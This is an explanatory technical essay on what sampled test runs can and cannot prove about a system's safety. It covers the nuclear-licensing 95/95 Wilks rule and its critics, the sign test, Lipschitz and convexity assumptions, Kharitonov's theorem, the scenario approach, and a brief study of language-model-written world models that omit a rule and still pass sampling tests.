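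Even when a system is finite, a black-box tester may need impractically many runs to prove it safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is decidable for software agents that are finite in a precise sense, which covers all real ones. But a verifier that can only call the agent and observe its replies needs at least (B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1 calls, where L and B are two of the constants that limit the agent's size. With fewer calls, the verifier will give the same verdict to some safe agent and some unsafe one. If L and B are both 10, it needs almost 26 billion calls.

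### If the system is smooth

The third premise fails if the analyst knows enough about the system to rule out every altered version. T′ reaches 19.5 at a point half a unit from the nominal run, which gave a rise of 10. If the analyst knew that the rise had a Lipschitz constant of 2, it could be at most 10 + 2 × 0.5 = 11 at that point, so no such bump could exist. A bound like this can prove that all inputs in a sphere around a run are safe, and with enough runs, such spheres can cover a whole region.

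*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) explains why sampling needs an assumption of this sort. The paper's method estimates the reachable set, which is the set of all outputs that the region can produce. It draws inputs, runs the system on them, takes the smallest convex set containing the outputs, and widens that set by a margin. If the widened set contains the reachable set and lies within the acceptance limits, the system is safe over the region.

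Lew and colleagues prove that, for a suitable sampling distribution and any continuous system, the estimate converges as the number of samples goes to infinity. But they write that, without a bound on steepness, one can construct problems that need arbitrarily many runs to reach a given accuracy. An analyst who knows only that the system is continuous therefore can't tell when to stop sampling.

One test case is a disc of radius 1, which the system stretches horizontally by a factor L. Suppose the analyst draws 1,000 inputs uniformly from the disc and wants at least one output within a horizontal distance of 0.1 from the far right end. With L = 1, about 1.9% of the disc leads there, and the chance that all 1,000 inputs miss that part is below one in 100 million. With L = 100, the system is just as simple but steeper. Only about 0.002% of the disc leads there, and the chance that all 1,000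 inputs miss that part is about 98%.

The runs can't establish the Lipschitz constant L, the bound on steepness. P/F and T′ give identical outputs at the five tested inputs, so any estimate of L from those outputs is the same for both, although P/F changes by at most about 1.3 per unit in the narrow region and T′ by about 20 in places. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change between every pair of inputs, so it has to come from physics, the program's code or an assumption. Even when L is known, the finite-sample guarantee of Lew and colleagues holds only with high probability, because the random inputs may still leave a gap.

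### Rules missing from a code world model

No finite Lipschitz constant exists for a system that jumps, such as a moving cart that loses its speed instantly when it hits a wall. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies what happens when a program leaves out the rule for such a jump and sampling fails to reveal the omission.

Aguilar Martín studies code world models, which are programs written by a language model to simulate an environment. A planner tries out actions in the simulation to decide what to do in the real environment. Developers usually accept the program once it reproduces a sample of observed transitions. In the simplest environment, a cart moves along a line with a small reward on the left and a larger one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the larger reward. The "blind" model is the correct program without the wall, and it matches the true environment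 exactly as long as the cart stays clear of the wall. The acceptance test compares the model with the true environment on 40 runs of random actions.

Aguilar Martín proves that if a random journey hits the wall with probability r, the test misses the omission with probability exactly (1 − r)⁴⁰. With the wall at position 8, he estimated r at 1.0%, and the formula predicted that the blind model would pass 66.2% of the time. It passed in 66.7% of 300 repetitions. He also proves a version of the third premise. If no sampled transition involves the wall, no score that evaluates the models only at the sampled inputs can distinguish the blind model from the true one. A stricter tolerance doesn't help, because the two models agree perfectly on every sampled transition.

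The next table uses a slightly higher estimate of r at position 8, which came from a second, larger sample. The table's last column shows how much worse the planner does when it uses the blind model, on a scale where 0 is the result of planning with the true model and 1 is the result of acting at random.

| Wall position | Random journeys that hit the wall | Probability that 40 journeys all miss it | Loss from the blind model |
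|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | below 0.0001% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 3.6% | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.98 |

Moving the wall further away makes the error much harder to find but barely reduces the harm it causes. In every episode, the planner drove the cart towards the reward it predicted beyond the wall and got stuck at the wall.

These blind models were written by hand. Aguilar Martín then had two sizes of GPT-5.4 write the program from 40 random journeys and a description that left out the wall at position 8. Of 40 independent samples, 20 contained no collision, and all 20 led to a program that had no wall, passed the test and got the cart stuck. When the description included the wall, all 40 programs were correct.

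In the first 20 samples, both sizes of the model wrote the exact rule whenever the sample contained a collision. This success was limited to simple barriers. When the hidden rule concerned a region in a plane, such as a disc that stops anything entering it, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule, even though the samples contained contacts with the region. In another environment, a pendulum with a stop on one side, four programs included the correct stop but also invented one on the other side, and their samples contained nothing that could rule it out.

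The environments are small, and Aguilar Martín designed them to make a planner run into the missing rule, so they don't show how common such omissions are in practice. They do show that r, the probability under random sampling, can be a poor guide to how often a rule matters in use. A random journey rarely reaches the wall at position 8, but a planner seeking the larger reward goes there every time.

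Aguilar Martín's earlier *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found the same pattern in games. One omitted rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule passed the sampling test with perfect accuracy, but the player relying on it won 40.4% of its games, against 49.5% for a player with the full rules. In Beacon, a game built for the purpose, a faulty program showed no mismatch in 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the test's 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner produced four mismatches, enough to reject the program.

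## What a set of clean runs does show: the 95/95 rule and its critics

Clean runs are evidence that the unsafe share of a region is small, though they cannot prove that every input in it is safe. If the analyst draws the inputs independently from the stated distribution, a larger number of clean runs supports a smaller upper bound on that share. In nuclear licensing the usual number is 59, and engineers call the method the 95/95 rule.

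### The largest of N outputs

Let Q be the γ-quantile of the output. Assume for now that the output varies continuously, so that no single value has a positive probability. One run gives an output at or below Q with probability γ. The largest of N outputs is at or below Q only if all N of them are, and since the runs are independent, the probability of that is γᴺ. Otherwise the largest output is above Q. The confidence is therefore

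β = 1 − γᴺ.

Ten runs gave a confidence of 40% for a coverage of 95%. With 59 runs, 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, so the confidence is just over 95%. With 58 it is 94.9%, just too low. (Pál and Makai give 58 in their papers of 2002 and 2005 because they round 58.4 down, but their 2013 paper uses 59.) Solving the formula for N gives the smallest number of runs for other levels.

| Coverage γ | Confidence β | Runs |
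|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 95% | 99% | 90 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99% | 99% | 459 |

Raising coverage takes more runs than raising confidence. Starting from the 59 runs of the 95/95 rule, an analyst needs 31 more to raise the confidence from 95% to 99%, but 240 more to raise the coverage from 95% to 99% instead.

Q is fixed but unknown, so the randomness in the formula comes only from the runs. If the largest of 59 outputs is below the acceptance limit, the analyst concludes that the unsafe share is below 5%. That conclusion can be wrong, but a system with an unsafe share of 5% or more produces 59 clean runs at most 4.85% of the time.

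The same 59 runs also give 90% coverage with 99.8% confidence, 98% coverage with about 70% confidence, and 99% coverage with 45% confidence. Pál and Makai object that infinitely many such pairs fit the same sample, while only one is mentioned in licensing. However, the pairs all lie on one curve and do not contradict each other. The practical risk is that someone quotes the 98% coverage without the 70% confidence that goes with it.

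If all N runs are clean, the largest unsafe share still open at 95% confidence is the ε that solves (1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small ε the logarithm of 1 − ε is close to −ε, so

ε ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the bound on the unsafe share is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. For 59 runs the rule gives 5.1%, and the exact bound is 4.95%.

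To turn such a result into a probability about the system itself, an analyst has to start with a distribution for the unsafe share. Pál and Makai include a version that starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N clean runs, the probability that the safe share exceeds γ is then 1 − γᴺ⁺¹. For 59 runs and γ = 0.95, this is 95.4%, nearly the same as before, but it now depends on the starting distribution.

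### Wilks's result and its use in licensing

The derivation does not depend on the shape of the output's distribution. Samuel Wilks, an American statistician, established this kind of result in 1941. According to Mendizábal Sanz, Wilks was answering a question from Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, who wanted limits that would contain a stated share of manufactured items with a stated confidence. Wilks sorted the sample and used values from it as the limits.

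This works because of a simple property of continuous distributions. Replace each output by the share of the distribution that lies below it. Whatever the original distribution was, the new numbers are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage of the largest output, or of the second largest, therefore behaves in the same way for a temperature as for a thickness of oxide. If an analyst uses the second largest of N outputs as the bound, the confidence is

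β = 1 − γᴺ − N(1 − γ)γᴺ⁻¹,

where the last term is the probability that exactly one output lies above Q. Reaching 95/95 with the second largest output takes 93 runs. It takes 124 runs with the third largest and 153 with the fourth. Henry Scheffé and John Tukey later extended the method to outputs that can jump or repeat a value. The coverage and confidence are then at least the stated ones.

The number of inputs does not appear in the formula either, so the 95/95 rule takes 59 runs whether there are two inputs or thirty. That many runs is enough because the rule bounds only a share of the outputs, not the worst one.

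Section 50.46, as amended in the late 1980s, allowed realistic calculations of pipe-break accidents if they met the limits with "a high level of probability". As Mendizábal Sanz points out, the amendment put no number on this phrase and did not mention the error from making a limited number of runs. In a 1989 guide, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted 95% as the probability but hardly discussed the confidence level. The first methods of this type fitted a simple formula to some runs of the code and then sampled the formula. At the end of the 1980s, GRS, a German reactor-safety organisation, began to sample the original code and apply Wilks's result. Most of the industry followed, including Westinghouse, and regulators then started to ask for an explicit confidence level. The 95/95 standard thus comes from guidance and practice, and as of July 2026 Section 50.46 still contains only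 the phrase "a high level of probability". *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, an article from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

In a licensing calculation, the analyst draws 59 sets of inputs, runs the code on each, and compares the highest peak cladding temperature with 2200 °F. The 5% the rule tolerates is a share of simulated accidents of one kind, not of the plant's operating time.

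Two shortcuts invalidate the guarantee. The first is Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the inputs evenly over each range. It often gives more precise estimates, but the runs are no longer independent, and Mendizábal Sanz advises against combining it with Wilks's method. The second is drawing a new batch after a bad one. If an analyst whose first 59 runs include a violation makes 59 more and reports only those, a system with an unsafe share of exactly 5% has a 9.5% chance of passing instead of 4.85%.

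### Repeating the analysis

Pál and Makai argue that a second analysis of the same plant should give roughly the same result as the first, and that the 95/95 rule fails this test. Suppose a company makes 59 runs and the regulator then makes 59 of its own. The two maxima come from the same distribution, so by symmetry the regulator's is higher with probability 1/2, in which case the company has a smaller margin than it reported. If the analysis is repeated n times, the first maximum is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1. Pál and Makai prove from this that the probability that at least k of the n later maxima exceed the first is 1 − k/(n + 1).

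The figure of one half shows little on its own, because it holds for any two independent results from the same continuous distribution, even two measurements that differ only in the sixth decimal place. The size of the difference matters, and Pál and Makai measured it in a simulation. Instead of running a reactor code, they drew random numbers from a lognormal distribution with a long upper tail and a 95% quantile of 27.73. Their first sample of 59 had a maximum of about 45, and they then drew 1,000 more samples of 59.

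The 1,000 maxima ranged from 22.04 to 132.27, and 234 of them were above 45. About 940 were above 27.73, and chance can explain the difference from the expected 952. So the guarantee held, but the bound varied by a factor of six. The extremes are rare. The lowest maximum still covers 88% of the distribution, and an output as high as 132 occurs about once in a million runs.

The variation matters most when the limit falls within the range of the maxima. Suppose the limit for this output is 40. Only 0.87% of outputs exceed 40, so the system easily meets a standard of 95% coverage. But 59 runs will all stay below 40 only about 60% of the time, so two analysts who work independently and correctly will reach opposite verdicts about 48% of the time.

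This part of the objection stands, though the rule mostly errs toward rejection. It seldom passes a system with an unsafe share above 5%, but it often rejects one with a share of 1%. The two analysts can also pool their runs. If both batches are clean, the 118 runs together bound the unsafe share at about 2.5%. If there is one violation across both batches, the pooled runs still meet 95/95, which then requires only 93 runs.

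### Looking for 25 bad states among 2,500

Pál and Makai also tested the rule on the imaginary device mentioned earlier, which breaks a limit in 25 of its 2,500 equally likely states. They gave each state a risk value from 0 to 1. The value is 0 for the safe states, between 0.08 and 0.2 for 22 of the bad ones, 0.3 for two, and 0.5 for the worst. In each trial, they drew N states at random and noted the highest risk among them. They ran 100 trials for each of three values of N. The table compares their counts with the expected ones, which follow from the probability of missing all 25 bad states, 0.99ᴺ, and the probability of hitting the worst, 1 − (2499/2500)ᴺ.

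| Runs per trial | Found no violation | Expected | Hit a state with risk 0.3 or 0.5 | Expected | Hit the worst state | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 55 | 55.3 | 7 | 6.8 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 90 | 45 | 40.5 | 9 | 10.2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 458 | 1 | 1.0 | 44 | 42.3 | 27 | 16.7 |

Most of the counts are close to what the formulas predict, except the 27 in the last row. The expected count there is 16.7, and chance alone produces 27 or more in fewer than one such experiment in 100, so this entry makes a random search look better than it is.

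Pál and Makai write that in 55% of the trials with 59 runs, the analyst falsely concludes that the device is safe. That is right by their stringent definition of safety, but the 95/95 rule only tests whether at least 95% of the outputs are acceptable. For this device 99% are, so an analyst who sees 59 clean runs correctly concludes that it meets the standard. In the other 45% of trials, the device fails the test even though it meets the standard.

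They also misinterpret the 95% confidence level, which describes how often the bound reaches the quantile, not the share of unsafe states that the analyst finds. They say that if a device has many unsafe states, one in 20 on average will remain undetected. But 59 runs can visit at most 59 states, so if 500 of the 2,500 states were unsafe, at least 441 would remain undetected.

The example does show that random sampling is a poor way to find one particular state. An analyst would need 7,488 random runs to have a 95% chance of hitting the worst state, about three times as many as it takes to try every state once. The remaining objection is to the choice of standard. If a violation in one state out of 2,500 would be a disaster, a rule that allows almost 5% of states to be unsafe is the wrong one, even when it works as intended.

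### Counting the acceptable runs

Pál and Makai recommend what they call the sign test as a replacement. It ignores the size of the outputs and counts only how many runs are acceptable. Let p be the safe share, the probability that a run is acceptable. The number of acceptable runs among N then has a binomial distribution, the one that also describes the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. If k runs turn out acceptable, the lower bound on p is the value at which a result of k or more would have a probability of only 5%. Clopper and Pearson published this type of bound in 1934. For 100 runs and 95% confidence, Pál and Makai give these values:

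| Acceptable runs out of 100 | Lower bound on the safe share |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.970 |
| 99 | 0.953 |
| 98 | 0.938 |
| 97 | 0.924 |
| 96 | 0.911 |

An analyst with 100 runs can therefore accept one violation, but not two, and still claim a safe share of 95%. The calculation should be exact. Pál and Makai also print a table based on a normal approximation, in which 108 good runs out of 110 are enough, but the exact binomial calculation gives that result a confidence of only 91.7%.

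If all runs are clean, the lower bound solves pᴺ = 0.05, the same equation as before. The sign test and the corresponding version of Wilks's method also always agree when some runs exceed the limit, because the second largest of 93 outputs, for example, is below the limit exactly when at most one run exceeds it. Mendizábal Sanz calls such methods duals of each other. The sign test is therefore no more repeatable than Wilks's method. With the limit of 40 in the lognormal example, two analysts who each applied the sign test to 59 runs would still disagree 48% of the time.

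An analyst who counts clean runs reports a bound on the safe share of inputs instead of a bound on the temperature, so the reader can't see how close the outputs came to the limit. A run that stays 1 °C below the limit counts the same as one that stays 500 °C below.

Pál and Makai themselves point out a problem with the sign test. Because the count is a whole number, the actual confidence jumps as the true safe share p changes, and it can be much higher than 95%. With 100 runs, the lower bound cannot exceed 0.970, so if p is 0.98, the bound is correct every time. The test therefore errs on the side of caution, and some good systems fail it.

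### Several limits at once

Pál and Makai stress one advantage of the sign test most: it handles several outputs directly, because a run counts as acceptable only if every output is within its limits. To show why this matters, they simulated 100 runs with two almost uncorrelated outputs, each drawn from a standard normal distribution and required to lie between −2 and 2. Each output fell outside its limits twice, in different runs. Each output considered alone therefore had 98 acceptable runs and a lower bound of 0.938, but only 96 runs were acceptable on both outputs, which gives a lower bound of 0.911.

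Here we know the true probabilities, so we can check the bounds. Each output is acceptable with probability 0.954, but both are acceptable at once with probability only about 0.911. An analyst who reported 0.938 as a lower bound for the whole system would be wrong.

In a second simulation, the correlation was 0.7. Each output had one violation, which gave separate bounds of 0.953, and the two bad runs gave a joint bound of 0.938. The true joint share is about 0.924, so the joint bound is too high and the method fails on this sample. A result this favourable occurs about 1.5% of the time.

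Analysts should count the runs in which every output stays within its limits, whether or not the outputs are dependent. Separate bounds do not become a joint bound when the outputs are independent. The gap between the separate and joint bounds is wider in the nearly independent sample than in the correlated one, because positively correlated outputs tend to break their limits in the same runs. Pál and Makai are therefore mistaken to advise testing for dependence first and treating the outputs separately only if they are independent.

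For reactors, Section 50.46 limits temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. According to Mendizábal Sanz, the amended rule did not make clear whether the "high level of probability" applied to each limit or to all of them together. He describes three ways to reach a joint 95/95.

The way that needs the fewest runs is to divide each output by its limit and keep the largest ratio in each run. That ratio is below 1 exactly when the run meets all the limits, so the analyst has a single output again and needs 59 runs, however many limits there are. The second way, Abraham Wald's method of 1943, gives a separate numerical bound for each output. The analyst takes the highest value of the first output, removes that run, takes the highest value of the second output among the remaining runs, and so on. The third way is to test each output separately at a stricter level, for example 97.5/97.5 for two outputs.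 It also works when different teams calculate the outputs with different codes.

| Number of outputs | Largest ratio | Wald's method | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 59 | 93 | 146 |
| 3 | 59 | 124 | 244 |

Pál and Makai are right that separate 95/95 results do not establish a joint one. But if the same 59 runs are clean on every output, the joint claim already holds without any more runs.

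### How far the bound overshoots

Defenders of the rule can point out that its bound usually lies well above the quantile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, worked this out for a normally distributed output. The true 95% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 59 outputs is on average 2.313 above it, or 40.6% further out. That is close to the 99th percentile. (They print "99.97th", which does not fit the value of 2.313.)

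The overshoot shrinks if the analyst makes more runs and takes a lower-ranking output as the bound. In the next table, the average coverage follows from Wilks's result, and the excess is from Hallee and Metzroth. The last column shows the range of the middle 90% of bounds that the same method gives for Pál and Makai's lognormal output, whose true quantile is 27.7.

| Runs | Output used as the bound | Average coverage | Average excess, normal output | Middle 90% of bounds, lognormal output |
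|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | largest | 98.3% | 40.6% | 28 to 58 |
| 93 | second largest | 97.9% | 28.6% | 28 to 46 |
| 124 | third largest | 97.6% | 23.6% | 28 to 42 |
| 153 | fourth largest | 97.4% | 20.9% | 28 to 40 |

All four versions meet 95/95, so the lower end of the range hardly moves. The additional runs bring down the upper end, so results vary less from one analysis to the next. For this reason, Hallee and Metzroth of Idaho National Laboratory recommended the 153-run version for the laboratory's own safety code. In the lognormal example with a limit of 40, two analysts reach different verdicts about 9% of the time if each makes 153 runs, compared with 48% if each makes 59.

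This remedy is awkward for anyone who wants safety over the whole region. When the bound is the fourth largest of 153 outputs, the system can pass even with three violations in the sample, each of which shows that the region is not entirely safe. The 59-run version at least never passes a system after a violation in the sample. An analyst who prefers the larger sample for its stability should therefore report any violations along with the bound.

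Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks' Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, defend the 59-run version for licensing. They used the reactor code TRACE to simulate an experiment in which water sprays cooled a bundle of electrically heated rods. They varied 31 inputs and made 1,000 runs with uniform input distributions and 1,000 with normal ones. They took the 95% point of each set as the true quantile, then drew 1,000 random subsets for each version of the rule. The largest of 59 outputs exceeded the quantile in 949 and 948 cases, the second largest of 93 in 955 and 958, and the third largest of 124 in 956 and 965. These counts agree with the theory to within about what chance allows. Since the subsets came from the same 1,000 runs, the exercise confirms the sampling argument for a realistic output but does not test whether the code describes the experiment correctly.

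Mui and Kozlowski argue that the higher versions help someone who wants an accurate value for the quantile, whereas a licensing analyst only needs assurance that a high value is still below the limit. The argument holds if the margin is large. If the margin is small, the overshoot will often cause an acceptable design to fail, so the extra runs are worth doing.

Their results also show how far outputs can exceed the 95% quantile. With uniformly distributed inputs, the quantile was 1054 °C and the hottest of the 1,000 runs reached 1092 °C. With normally distributed inputs, the quantile was only 11 °C higher, at 1065 °C, but the hottest run was 81 °C higher, at 1173 °C. A 95/95 result does not account for uncertainty about the input distributions or show how high the top 5% of outputs can go.

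Hessling (2016), in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, finds a large bias and a large sampling variance in the bounds, and says that up to 10% of them may fail, not 5%. He measures failure against what he calls the true result. The 10% cannot be the rate at which the largest of 59 outputs falls below the 95% quantile, because that rate is 4.85%. A 95/95 guarantee on its own would allow nearly 10% of future outputs to exceed the bound, because the coverage could be exactly 95% in 95% of samples and zero in the rest, which averages 90.25%. When the bound is the largest of 59 outputs, though, a further run exceeds it only one time in 60.

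Hessling's other criticism is harder to answer. Wilks was working with experimental samples, such as items off a production line, where the inspector has only the measurements. An analyst with a computer model knows the distributions of the inputs and can choose which inputs to run, but the rule makes little use of either. Hessling proposes calculating which inputs to run instead of choosing them at random. How much this helps depends on what else the analyst knows about the system. In the power-and-flow example, one run at the worst corner gives the true maximum of 13.75, whereas the largest of 59 random runs is typically about 13.1.

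## Assumptions that let a few runs, or a proof, cover every input

One run at the worst corner shows more than 59 random runs only if the analyst knows which corner is worst. In the power-and-flow example, the temperature rise always increases with power and decreases with flow. An analyst who knows this can prove the narrow region safe with one run at the highest power and lowest flow, where the rise is 11.67, below the limit of 12.

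Weaker assumptions can also support a proof, but they usually take more runs.

### Monotone and convex systems

A system is monotone if increasing any one input moves its output in a known direction. Even when some inputs in a region are unsafe, monotonicity lets a few runs map most of the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. In the wide region, a run at power 110 and flow 9.5 gives a rise of 11.58, which proves that every input with a flow of at least 9.5 is safe. A run at power 105 and flow 8.5 gives a rise of 12.35, so every input with at least that much power and at most that much flow is unsafe.

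*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes the same property in systems that change over time, such as chemical reactions and traffic networks. If one run starts at least as high as another in every variable, it stays at least as high at all later times. The runs from the lowest and highest starting states then enclose all the others.

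The justification for assuming monotonicity has to come from physics or from the system's equations. Two runs can refute monotonicity, but no finite number of runs can prove it for a black box. The system with the backup pump in the earlier example is not monotone, because a second fault starts the pump and lowers the peak temperature.

Convexity is a weaker assumption that doesn't require the analyst to know which direction is worse. A function is convex if, between any two points, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those points. Its highest value on the segment between them is therefore at one end. To find the highest output over a box, the analyst only needs the output to be convex in each input separately. From any point in the box, moving one input at a time to the worse end of its range never lowers the output and ends at a corner. So the highest output in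 the box is at a corner.

The power-and-flow system meets this condition because P/F is linear in the power and convex in the flow. Four runs, one at each corner, are therefore enough to check any rectangle of powers and flows. The condition also holds for y = 10 + 4ab, the example in which varying one input at a time never changed the output from 10. Running the four corners gives the true maximum of 14.

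Without convexity, the worst input may lie inside the box. For example, the function 13 − 2a² equals 11 at a = −1 and a = 1 but 13 at a = 0.

### Kharitonov's theorem

In control engineering, the requirement is often that a system settles back to rest after a disturbance, which engineers call stability. For a linear differential equation with constant coefficients a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, stability depends on the roots of the polynomial

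p(z) = a₀ + a₁z + … + aₙzⁿ.

The system is stable exactly when every root of its characteristic polynomial has a negative real part. If the engineer knows each coefficient only to within an interval, there are infinitely many polynomials to check.

Vladimir Kharitonov proved in 1978 that checking four of the polynomials is enough, whatever their degree. In each, every coefficient is at the low or high end of its interval. Starting with a₀, the patterns are low-low-high-high, high-low-low-high, high-high-low-low and low-high-high-low, each repeated until it covers all the coefficients. In *Kharitonov's Theorem with Degree Drop*, Stefan, Welters and Elsinger (2025) give an example with a₀ between 10 and 21, a₁ between 46 and 50, a₂ between 38 and 40, a₃ between 6 and 12, and a₄ between 0 and 1.

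| Polynomial | Highest real part of any root |
|---|---|
| 10 + 46z + 40z² + 12z³ | −0.28 |
| 21 + 46z + 38z² + 12z³ + z⁴ | −1.00 |
| 21 + 50z + 38z² + 6z³ + z⁴ | −0.77 |
| 10 + 50z + 40z² + 6z³ | −0.25 |

All four Kharitonov polynomials are stable, so every polynomial in the family is stable. The box of coefficients has 32 corners, but only four need checking. With 21 uncertain coefficients, the box would have more than two million corners, and four checks would still be enough. Kharitonov's original theorem didn't allow the leading coefficient to reach zero, as a₄ does here, but Hernandez and Dormido showed in 1996 that the same four polynomials suffice in that case too.

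The proof uses the fact that roots move continuously as the coefficients change, so a stable polynomial can become unstable only if a root crosses the imaginary axis, where z = iω for some real ω. At a fixed ω, the even powers of z contribute only to the real part of p(iω) and the odd powers only to the imaginary part. The family's values at iω therefore fill a rectangle whose corners are the values of the four Kharitonov polynomials. A root reaches the axis only if this rectangle contains zero for some ω, and Stefan and colleagues prove that it never does when the four polynomials are stable.

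The coefficients have to vary independently, because otherwise a check of the extremes can fail. Suppose that a single quantity t between 0 and 2 affects three coefficients at once:

p(z) = z³ + (1 + t)z² + (1 + t)z + (4t + 0.5).

A polynomial of this form, with positive coefficients, is stable exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the constant term. At t = 0 the product is 1 and the constant is 0.5, and at t = 2 the product is 9 and the constant is 8.5, so the system is stable at both ends. At t = 1 the product is 4 and the constant is 4.5, so the system is unstable there, as it is over about 70% of the range.

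Wang, Wang and Yu report in *Stability of Polytopic Polynomial Matrices* that Bialas claimed to have proved that checking the corners is enough to determine whether a matrix whose entries vary within intervals is stable, and that Barmish and Hollot then found a counterexample. The polynomial above gives another counterexample. It is the characteristic polynomial of the matrix with rows (−t, −0.5, 3), (0, 0, 1) and (1, −4, −1), in which only one entry varies.

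Wang and colleagues also describe a partial remedy, the edge theorem. If the coefficients are constants plus fixed multiples of the uncertain quantities, checking the edges of the family, not only its corners, is enough. In the example, the whole range of t is one edge, and checking it reveals the instability. Ackermann showed that when the coefficients depend nonlinearly on the uncertain quantities, checking a subset of the family generally guarantees nothing about the rest.

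### Covering the region with runs

An analyst who cannot assume monotonicity or convexity may still know a Lipschitz constant L. If every input in the region lies within a distance r of a tested input, and the output at every tested input is at least L·r below the limit, then the whole region is safe, because the output at an untested input can exceed the output at the nearest tested input by at most L·r.

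The difficulty is that the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Suppose there are d variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, that L = 1, and that every output is 0.1 below the limit. If the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any coordinate, each run covers a cube with sides of 0.2. Five such cubes fit along each edge of the region, so covering it takes 5ᵈ runs.

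If the output is affine, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each of the d inputs, then d + 1 well-chosen runs determine it everywhere, and the analyst can calculate the worst corner of the region. Samari and colleagues describe a version for systems that change over time. If the next state is a fixed linear function of n state variables and m control inputs, a single experiment of n + m steps can determine the system, as long as the measurements are free of noise and the steps are varied enough.

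The next table compares the number of runs that can prove a region safe under each assumption.

| What the analyst knows | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worse direction for each input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The output is affine | 3 | 11 | 51 |
| The output is convex in each input | 4 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| L = 1, and every output is 0.1 below the limit | 25 | about 9.8 million | about 9 × 10³⁴ |

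Choosing the runs more cleverly doesn't reduce the numbers in the last row. With fewer than 5ᵈ runs, the cubes have a total volume below 1, so some input lies more than 0.1 from every run. A system's output could be exactly 0.1 below the limit at every run, then rise with a slope of 1 and exceed the limit at that input. Choosing each run based on the earlier ones doesn't help, because all the outputs are the same. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, uses this argument for the related task of finding a nearly optimal input, and proves that a plain grid is the best method in the worst case, to within one run.

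Benning also considers smoother systems, in which L limits how fast the slope changes rather than the slope itself. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the exponent is half as large. With ten inputs, halving the margin multiplies the runs by about 32 instead of 1,024.

If the outputs are further below the limit, each run covers more of the region. In the narrow power-and-flow region, the rise changes by at most 1/9 per unit of power and at most 105/81, about 1.30, per unit of flow. Power differs from its nominal value by at most 5 and flow by at most 1. Starting from the nominal rise of 10, the rise can therefore reach at most

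10 + 5 × 0.111 + 1 × 1.30 = 11.85,

which is below 12. The nominal run, which says nothing about the region by itself, proves it safe when combined with these two bounds. It matters that there are two. If the analyst used 1.3 as a single constant for both inputs and measured distance in a straight line, the same calculation would give 16.6 and prove nothing.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant from the runs

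The steepest change between any two runs gives only a lower bound on L, as the altered system T′ showed, and the proof needs an upper bound. Suppose that all 25 runs on the unit square give an output exactly 0.1 below the limit. The estimate of L is then zero, so the whole region appears safe by a margin of 0.1. If the true L is 3, the output between the runs could still rise by 0.3 and exceed the limit by 0.2.

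The proof needs the value of the Lipschitz constant, so knowing only that one exists doesn't help. As Samari and colleagues note, one always exists on a closed and bounded region if the system is locally Lipschitz. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) calls strong safety guarantees for black boxes "generally infeasible" when such constants are unknown.

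### The scenario approach: choosing a design from sampled inputs

The methods so far apply to a finished design. In the scenario approach, an engineer uses sampled inputs to choose the design. Ideally, the engineer would find the cheapest design that meets the limits at every input, but this means satisfying infinitely many conditions. The engineer instead draws N inputs independently from the input distribution and finds the cheapest design that meets the limits at all N.

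With confidence β, the unsafe share of the chosen design is then at most ε. This holds for any input distribution. It requires that, at each fixed input, the condition on the design is convex in the design variables, although it can depend on the inputs in any way. If there are n design variables, the number of samples must satisfy

Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ 1 − β, summed over i from 0 to n − 1.

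The left side is the probability of seeing fewer than n violations in N runs when each run has a probability ε of violating.

With one design variable, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ 1 − β, which is Wilks's formula. Suppose the only design variable is the temperature rise that a plant's pipes are rated for, and an engineer wants the lowest rating that covers all the samples. That rating is the highest sampled rise, the same bound as in the 95/95 rule.

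For an unsafe share of 0.001 and a confidence of 99%, the exact condition gives 4,603 samples, the same number that Bai and colleagues drew in their stability test. Many engineers use a simpler formula instead,

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/(1 − β)) + n),

which gives 11,211. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, derived a tighter formula that is still simple. It replaces the factor 2 with about 1.58 and n with n − 1.

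| Design variables | Simple formula | Alamo and colleagues | Exact condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,211 | 7,286 | 4,603 |
| 10 | 29,211 | 21,524 | about 18,780 |

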